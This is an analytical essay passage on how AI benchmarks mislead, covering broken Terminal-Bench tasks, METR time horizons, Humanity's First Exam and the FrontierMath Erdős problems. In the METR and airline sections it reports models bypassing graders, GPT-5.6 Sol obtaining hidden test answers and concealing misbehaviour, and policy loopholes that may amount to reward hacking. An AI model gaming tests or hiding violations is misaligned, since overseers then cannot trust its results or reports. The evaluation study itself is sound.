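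1. If the reference solution fails, the task counts as broken. This caught 14 tasks.
2. If infrastructure problems, such as an environment that doesn't start, caused at least half of the agents' failures, the failures say little about the agents. This caught 8.
3. If there is firm evidence, separate from the score, that an agent can pass only by bypassing the grader, the task needs a new grader. This caught 4.
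4. If the reference solution has run at least once and passed every time, the task is a "certified-unsolved candidate". There were 78 of these.
5. The remaining 21 tasks stayed uncertified, because the records contained no successful run of a reference solution.

The order affects the counts. A task with a broken reference solution and a faulty environment appears only among the 14, so the 8 and the 4 are not totals for those problems. The reference solution comes first because if the author's own answer fails, there is no evidence that anyone could pass.

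Two tasks that both show 0% on a leaderboard illustrate why the checks were worth doing. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, and a typical failed attempt used about 275,000 tokens. The reference solution passed and the infrastructure mostly worked, so the agents seem to have had a real chance of solving the task. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

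Still, the 78 surviving tasks have not been shown to be hard. For 53 of them, only one run of the reference solution was recorded, so nobody knows whether it would pass again. Requiring two runs would have left only 25 tasks. An agent may also have spent its time installing software and never reached the intended problem. Finally, the results come from particular agents with particular budgets and may not hold for later agents.

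The most serious limit is that one passing solution doesn't show that the grader accepts other correct solutions. The table-of-contents task from SWE-Bench Pro could pass all of these checks, because its reference solution prints two spaces and passes, its infrastructure could be perfect, and there may have been no attempt to bypass the grader. If every agent followed the instructions and printed one space, they would all fail, and the task would look sound but unsolved. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the instructions with the test, or have someone who hasn't seen the reference solution write another one.

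Such flaws can't be identified from pass rates alone. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. On average, agents passed the ambiguous ones 17% of the time and the broken or unpredictable ones 18%, about what one would expect from tasks that are simply difficult. The researchers suggest giving agents hints one at a time while keeping everything else the same, an experiment nobody has yet run on these tasks. If agents succeed after a small hint about a missing detail, they probably lacked information. If they still fail after substantial guidance, the task is more likely to be hard in the way its author intended.

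### Verdict and quality

The table below sorts the examples by what the grader decided and what the work was worth. It omits pipeline-tied-weights, where the agents produced nothing to judge. An example's column depends on the claim being tested. A patch that fixes the bug in ugly code belongs on the left if the question is whether the model can fix the bug, and on the right if the question is whether a maintainer would merge it, which is the standard used for patches here.

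| | Good work | Inadequate work |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | The half or so of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge, after METR's correction | Test-passing patches that break other code or fall below a project's standards; a registration page that still demands an email address; a Terminal-Bench run that bypasses the grader |
| Grader fails it | A table of contents with the one space that the instructions specify; a working patch without the name get_annotation; the models' 61 correct answers on MMLU | Failed patches that METR's maintainers also rejected; probably the 33 attempts at iron-codex |

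## METR's time horizon: how much success is required, and does cheating count?

In the Terminal-Bench study, a run that bypassed the grader did not count as an honest pass. METR also has to decide whether to count such runs when it calculates its best-known statistic, the time horizon. For one model in June 2026, the horizon was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on that decision. The horizon also depends on how often a model must succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is nearly five hours at a 50% success rate but less than half an hour at 80%.

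### From runs to hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR proposed the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores make it hard to tell what a system could do in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

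1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools.
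3. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Software and staff flag runs that look like cheating, and several people review those.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and H is the 50% horizon, the curve is

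ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H ÷ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. The slope s is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

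### Five hours or seven seconds

On the original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, or 3.42 doublings. Over that range the log-odds of success fall by 1.39, so the slope is about 0.4 per doubling of task length.

To reach a 99% success rate, the log-odds have to rise by 4.60 from the 50% point. They rise by 0.4 each time the task length halves, so the task would have to be halved about 11.3 times, making it roughly 2,600 times shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes.

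| Required success rate | Task length on Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 90% | 7 min |
| 95% | 2 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

An optimist could use the top row to claim that the model sometimes does a week's work, and a sceptic could use the bottom row to claim that nobody can depend on it for anything. Both rows come from the same curve, but only the 50% and 80% rows are METR's estimates. The others are based on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

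There are good reasons to doubt the bottom row. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the grader wrongly rejected correct work on 2% of tasks, no model could score 99% at any task length without cheating.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies at the edge of this flat stretch, so a small change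 in its success rate could move that horizon a long way.

A comparison with GPT-5 shows how unreliable the extrapolation is. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. Extending both curves to 99% gives 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. A modest error in either slope could reverse that order, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5 is the more dependable model.

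### Is half the time enough?

Few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time, unless they could check the results easily. METR uses the 50% horizon anyway, mainly for statistical reasons. Tasks on both sides of the 50% point help to locate it, whereas a 99% horizon depends on rare failures. In 100 runs, a model with a 99% success rate fails about once and a model with a 97% rate about three times, a difference that is hard to distinguish from luck.

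METR also argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring a higher success rate mostly delays when models reach a given horizon. The original paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 80% horizons would reach 4 hours 49 minutes about two years after Opus 4.5's 50% horizon did. This is a reasonable argument for using the 50% figure to track progress, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a model today.

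A model with a 50% success rate can also be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. A user could safely delegate the first third if they could recognise those tasks in advance, but the time horizon doesn't identify them. A pass^k score, which counts only tasks solved on all k attempts, would at least show how many there are.

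Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in real work, especially at the 80% success level. He relies partly on OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

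Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a rough comparison.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

Each column comes from only two success rates, and the 80% row extends the curve far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. Still, the figures fit Naam's complaint, because the 50% horizon grew fast while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

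Task length is not the only thing that makes this work hard. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and its reviews of code patches showed how much success rates can fall when people judge the whole result.

### Uncertain hours

The human times are another source of error. Because METR averages only successful human attempts, a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. ARC-AGI-3's baseline has the same problem, since it leaves out players who got stuck. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A five-hour horizon would become roughly six and a half to seven and a half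 hours, with no change in what the model did.

A larger error is possible if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should.

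Time horizons are also harder to estimate for good models, because METR can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

METR (2026) had already enlarged the task set in January with Time Horizon 1.1. This raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR also removed or changed some tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

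### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

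| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task six times. It solves the task twice without cheating, fails once without cheating, and passes three times by cheating. Its success rate is two out of six (33%) if cheating counts as failure, two out of three (67%) if METR discards the cheating runs, and five out of six (83%) if cheating counts as success. If it passes all six runs by cheating, the three treatments give 0%, no result, and 100%.

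METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This measures how often a model completes the task within the rules, which is what an employer would usually want to know. But it can understate capability, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. It can also overstate capability if reviewers miss some of the cheating.

Discarding the runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in them as in its honest runs. That would be wrong if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

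Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get the grader to accept its work by any means. Someone who wants to know whether the grader is secure needs this figure. It is a poor measure of software skill, and the 270-hour estimate is far above 16 hours, the point where METR's tasks stop giving reliable results.

Each cheating run is weak evidence about whether the model can do the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capable model cheats in 30% of runs and an incapable one in 60%, because it gets stuck more often. By Bayes' rule, one cheating run lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 33%. If both cheated equally often, the probability would stay at 50%. Nobody knows the real rates for Sol, so we can't tell how much its cheating should count against it.

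METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would have put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

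### The airline customer

Seven months earlier, another unexpected solution, this one on τ²-bench, had been received much more favorably. In this benchmark, a model deals with customers while following a company's rules. In one scenario, a distressed airline customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline doesn't allow this, and the correct response in the benchmark is to refuse.

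Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the customer first, for an extra charge, and then changing the flights. The model combined two rules in the written policy, one letting basic economy passengers change cabin and the other letting passengers in other classes change flights. The benchmark marked the proposal as a failure.

Anthropic presented the answer as legitimate, creative problem solving. It added that finding clever ways round intended limits could, in other contexts, count as reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author didn't want). The company's system card, a technical report on the model, describes the same behaviour less favourably. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes two "loopholes". One was the cabin upgrade, and the other was to treat cancelling and rebooking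 as different from modifying a booking.

The failing mark correctly records that the model didn't refuse when the benchmark's author expected it to, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model can understand a policy and use it to help a customer. A model that refused would have passed even if it had never noticed that an upgrade was possible.

### Skill, disobedience or both

An unintended solution can show both skill and disobedience. It shows skill if it was hard to find, and disobedience if the model had good reason to know that the person who set the task had ruled it out.

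Opus 4.5 showed a skill the task was meant to test, since a service agent has to combine rules like these. The argument that it disobeyed is weak, because the written policy allowed each step. But an airline may sell inflexible tickets so that it can charge more for flexible ones. It might accept a customer paying for the upgrade but object to one who pays nothing and cancels to rebook. The benchmark's designer would have to say which of these the policy was meant to prevent.

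Getting hold of hidden answers can also take skill, but it doesn't show that Sol could write the required software, which is the skill METR was trying to measure. Where the task had forbidden the method, Sol was also disobeying instructions. Exploiting a bug that the instructions never mentioned is less clearly disobedient, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. METR also reported that Sol concealed misbehaviour, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules.

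An evaluator could separate these explanations by changing the rules and running the task again. If the airline's policy explicitly banned upgrades made in order to change flights, a model that had merely found a gap in the original policy should refuse, and one that carried on would be disobeying. For a coding task, the evaluator could close the security hole. If the model then solved the task honestly, its earlier cheating should not count as evidence that it lacked the capability.

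METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was visible, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. A future model that appears to cheat much less may be following the rules better or hiding its violations better. METR thinks a pre-release test can't establish which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

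In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

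One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. To interpret that result, we would also need to know how many human designs the same researchers would have found useful. Another task, scoring philosophical arguments, did include a human comparison, and the models did worse than people.

Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to train them on work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a choice was good. This may partly explain why models are better at coding than at tasks that require judgement. Such work is also harder to grade for the same reason. An evaluation design, for example, has no hidden test suite for a model to exploit, but its grade depends on what METR's staff consider useful.

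## Humanity's First Exam: right once or right every time?

GPT-5 solved some of METR's tasks on every attempt and others only sometimes, a difference that a 50% time horizon doesn't show. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures this difference on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports results for 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average score was 85.8% when they had to be right on every attempt and every variation of a question.

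### Mugs and neon letters

The exam has 544 questions, 316 of which include an image. One sample question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons ("green; yellow; white; blue; blue"). Models from several companies got these questions wrong.

The questions come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search or code. Google DeepMind published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private so that companies can't train on them.

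| Measure | What it counts | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Questions answered correctly on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Families solved at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | Families with all four questions right on all four attempts | 80.5% to 92.4% |

The last measure gives credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, so a model that gets 15 right has 94% accuracy on that family but receives no credit. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the Family Reliability Gap. It was 7.6 percentage points for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 80.1 points for the worst.

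Faisal reports that each model answered every question six times, although the measure needs only four attempts. Astra's 92.4% is not a whole number of families out of 136, so the score is presumably an average over the ways of picking four of the six answers.

### Where the wrong answers fall

Let p be the chance that a model answers a question correctly, and suppose its attempts are independent. It gets k attempts in a row wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one right in every other case, so

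pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

It gets all k right with probability

pass^k = p^k

For p = 0.97 and k = 4, pass@4 is 1 − 0.03^4, or 99.9999%, and pass^4 is 0.97^4, or 88.5%. The same model therefore looks practically perfect on pass@4 but fails about one question in nine on pass^4.

The models' errors must cluster in a limited number of families. A family needs 16 correct answers, so if errors were independent, the expected rate at 97% accuracy would be 0.97^16, or 61%. Even at 98% accuracy it would be only 72%, well below the reported 85.8%. The 88.5% figure is close to the reported rate, but it is for four attempts at one question, so the match is not evidence that errors are independent.

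Four attempts at all 544 questions produce 2,176 answers, of which about 65 are wrong at 97% accuracy. The number of families with at least one wrong answer depends on how those 65 errors are distributed.

| Pattern of errors at 97% accuracy | Families spoiled, out of 136 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random over all answers | 52 | 61% |
| The same questions wrong on every attempt, scattered at random over families | 16 | 88.5% |
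| Whole families wrong on every attempt | 4 | 97% |
| Reported average of the top five | 19 | 85.8% |

The reported average is closest to the second pattern, but a mixture could also produce it, for example if a model gets some questions wrong half the time and some families are harder than others. With 65 wrong answers in 19 families, a spoiled family averages between three and four errors out of 16. Those errors could come from one question that the model gets wrong on all four attempts, or from a few errors scattered across the family. An evaluator would need the results for each question to tell which.

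Images account for much of the clustering. Kelly and colleagues classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). If all the visual errors came from questions with images, models got those questions wrong at least roughly twice as often as text questions. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

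Clustering helps users who can work out where the errors are. Someone who finds that a model keeps misjudging paths on a map, for example, can stop asking it about maps. But clustering also makes it harder to remove errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, which fails whenever that answer is wrong, as Pushkin and Abbé found with Checker Jumping.

### Does the model have the ability?

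The top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, meaning they solved every family at least once. An optimist can take this as evidence that they have the ability and sometimes fail to use it. How strong that evidence is depends on what counts as solving a family. If a model must get each of the four questions right on at least one attempt, the top five were able to answer every question in the exam. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model could get one of the four questions wrong every time and still score 100%.

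Lucky guesses are also more likely on some questions than on others. A model that guesses at random whether three, four or five mugs have no steam will be right at least once in four attempts 80% of the time. A model that guesses the colours of the neon sign's five letters from a list of six will get the whole sequence right about once in 7,776 attempts. One success is therefore strong evidence that a model can do the neon sign task, but weak evidence that it can do the mug task. Under Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, a model must succeed reliably under some set of conditions, so one right answer in four would not be enough in either case. The top models seem to meet that standard on most of the exam, given their 97% accuracy on single attempts.

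A sceptic can reply that none of this helps a shop that wants to count its stock from photographs. At 97% accuracy, about one count in 33 is wrong, and the wrong counts look just like the right ones, so the shop has to either check every count or accept the errors. The model can't do this job, even if it could count the stock in any particular photograph correctly on some attempts.

I think both are right about the claims they are making, but the sceptic needs to specify how many answers count as "every time". If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy gets 100 answers in a row right only 5% of the time. Passing a family also doesn't establish that a model is dependable on it, because a model that gets one answer in ten wrong would still get all 16 right 19% of the time. Using four attempts is as much a convention as METR's use of a 50% success rate, and a user with a thousand photographs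 needs a much stricter test.

### Reliability as a separate quantity

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's confidence indicates when it will fail) and safety (how often it causes harm and how severe that harm is).

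For consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, find the success rate p, and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

This measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two hypothetical models with the same accuracy show why the measure might matter.

| | Always solves half the tasks, never the other half | Has a 50% chance on every task |
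|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank these models as equals. The model in the right-hand column will solve almost any task after a few tries, so someone who can easily check answers would prefer it. Someone who can't check them would prefer the other model and learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, and in a corrected part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse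 when the researchers reworded the instructions. The variations in Humanity's First Exam test something similar to this rewording.

The paper acknowledges an objection that reliability is redundant once a model is capable enough. This is true only when a model is right 100% of the time, which leaves no inconsistency to measure. Below that, models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. The error patterns worked out above all had 97% accuracy, but their family scores ranged from 61% to 97%. A more practical version of the objection is that the best way to make a model reliable may be to make it more accurate. Astra came top of Humanity's First Exam on both single attempts and family pass^4, which fits this idea.

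That ranking is a poor test of it, though, because the exam and the Princeton researchers define "reliability" differently. Family pass^4 falls whenever a model gets a family wrong, including a family it gets wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure gives a perfect score for failing every time. A program that returned a blank page for every question would score 0% on family pass^4 and 1 on consistency. The consistency measure is useful for finding out how predictable a model's results are, but it isn't enough on its own for choosing a model.

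Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone asking for story ideas would rather not get the same one every time. The researchers accept this for the sequence of steps an agent takes in creative work, and let users leave the consistency of those steps out of the score. The objection doesn't apply to tasks with one correct answer, such as counting mugs.

Their results are limited because they used one harness per benchmark and turned off random word choice wherever the settings allowed it, which may make the models look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They also point out that how much reliability matters depends on who sees the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable running alone.

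### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's First Exam takes its name from a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. According to the University of Sydney's *ai is failing humanitys last exam* (2026), its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that about 13,000 questions remained from some 70,000 attempts, and further review cut these to 2,500. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out.

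Samuel Bowman's warning against underclaiming applies especially to a score like that. Suppose one model can answer 90% of the questions that experts submit, and another can answer 10%. If the organisers of each test discard every question their model gets right, both models score close to zero on the questions that remain. The absolute score therefore provides almost no information about ability. Later models are less affected, since nobody used them to choose the questions. Live Science reports that the best score had reached 48.4% by February 2026, an improvement that is more informative about ability than the original 2.7%.

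Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The organisers keep the 194 sound questions that the models get wrong. They also keep all 30 faulty ones if the models' answers never match the wrong keys, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the reference answer incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. The sample was limited to questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

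Humanity's First Exam used a milder filter. A seed question had to meet these conditions:

- It had to test a single skill.
- At least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues used GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
- Reviewers had to agree that it was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

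One wrong answer out of 20 was therefore enough to keep a question. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors were independent, the question would still pass this filter 46% of the time. The filter removed questions that the models answered correctly all 20 times, but a remaining question could still be one that every model was able to answer. The models at the top of the results, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are also newer than the five used for screening.

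So Bowman's point applies, but less strongly than it does to Humanity's Last Exam. The results can't be read as a failure rate for easy questions in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five models answered 95% of all easy questions correctly every time, and the exam came entirely from the other 5%. If the newer models also never failed on the discarded questions, a 14% failure rate on the exam would mean a 0.7% failure rate on easy questions as a whole. The real figure can't be calculated from the exam, because it leaves out the questions that all five models got right every time.

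The filter also makes the reliability gap larger than it would be on an unselected set. It removed most of the questions that every model always gets right, which add nothing to the gap. Questions that a model gets right three times out of four add a lot to the gap and easily pass the filter, so the exam was bound to contain many of them.

The requirement that failures look absurd has a similar effect on readers. Google DeepMind's researchers started with failures that had spread widely on social media, then wrote new questions to surprise people in the same way. Readers who wonder how a model that does advanced mathematics can fail the neon sign question are having the reaction it was chosen to produce, and their surprise doesn't show how common such failures are.

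Selection didn't make Astra give wrong answers, though, so the model does sometimes fail on simple questions. Comparisons between models also hold up fairly well, because all 18 answered the same questions. They may be slightly biased, since Google and Anthropic each had two models on the screening panel and OpenAI had one. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same company, the exam contains slightly more questions that suit OpenAI. With only 136 families, gaps of a few points between models could also be due to chance.

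Drawing questions at random from what people ask, without first trying them on a model, would give a better estimate of reliability on easy tasks. This would take many more questions, because most would produce no errors.

### How people did

Four people answered each seed question, and Faisal reports that they were right 90.8% of the time. The best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, though their figure also covers the variations. A headline writer could accurately claim either that AI fails questions a child could answer or that the best models beat people on them.

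Filtering affected the human score too. Every seed in the final exam had at least three correct answers from the four people, so their average couldn't have been below 75%. If the 90.8% covers only the 136 final seeds, about 50 seeds had one wrong answer and the rest had none. The exam kept questions that some model had failed and most people had passed, which favored the people. Even so, the best models scored higher than the people on single attempts.

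People's mistakes on these questions could come from carelessness or honest disagreement. Whether a mug near the middle of a photograph is "in the forefront" is partly a matter of opinion, so a model could also lose credit for a defensible answer. Because three out of four people agree, the answer key is unlikely to be completely wrong, a safeguard that expert questions often lack.

The 90.8% comes from different people answering a question once, so it can't be compared with family pass^4. If one person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and the errors were independent, that person would get all 16 answers in a family right only 21% of the time. The real figure is probably much higher, since someone who has counted the mugs correctly once will usually count them correctly again. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same person all four questions in a family on four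 days, far enough apart that they couldn't remember their answers.

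## Unsolved Erdős problems: is 2 out of 68 a failure?

The questions in Humanity's First Exam were so easy that people could agree on the answers without special knowledge. In September 2026, Epoch AI published results from a benchmark at the other extreme, made up of questions nobody had answered. They come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five AI models attempted 68 of them. One model solved two, and the other four solved none.

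### The list and the grader

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of 1,217 Erdős problems, picked the 68 from the 652 that were still open. His main condition, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), was that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom had earlier criticised people who used his whole site to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems as important as the ones he picked.

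Open problems have no answer key, so the models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. They worked without human help or internet access but had a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model got one attempt per problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours.

A proof that passes the Lean checker is almost certainly correct, but writing one can be much more work than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model that found such a proof in Epoch AI's test would probably have run out of money before earning any credit.

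### Two, three or five solutions

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved the two problems. The other models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Astra's success rate was 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10%. The interval shows how much the score might change on a different list of equally hard problems. On the same list, it would probably change little, because Epoch AI ran Astra on these two problems ten times in total, and it succeeded every time for less than $300.

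Astra also solved a third problem in the official run, but Epoch AI later excluded it because the solution cost $405, above the $300 cap per attempt. Epoch AI had measured spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts meant to stop at $300 had cost around $550.

That solution was to the first problem on Bloom's site, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best sets known before Astra's proof, it was about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number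 can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n if the set is large enough, but the official score counts its attempt as a failure.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness, and it solved two further problems.

| What counts | Solved | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, $300 limit | 2 | 2.9% | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
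| Official run, at the limit Astra really had | 3 | 4.4% | About $37,000 | About $12,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | 7.4% | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

The middle row is an estimate based on the spending Adamczewski and Bloom report. The bottom row is closer to pass@k than to a single attempt, although k varied by problem. More money and more attempts both helped. Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, and Astra solved two of them in only one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

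Other people and systems have since solved more of the list. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 solved problems (25%) by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The page includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and with or without AI, so the 25% is not any one model's score. But it shows that someone could solve at least 12 of the problems that Astra had failed to solve two months earlier.

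### What the 68 problems represent

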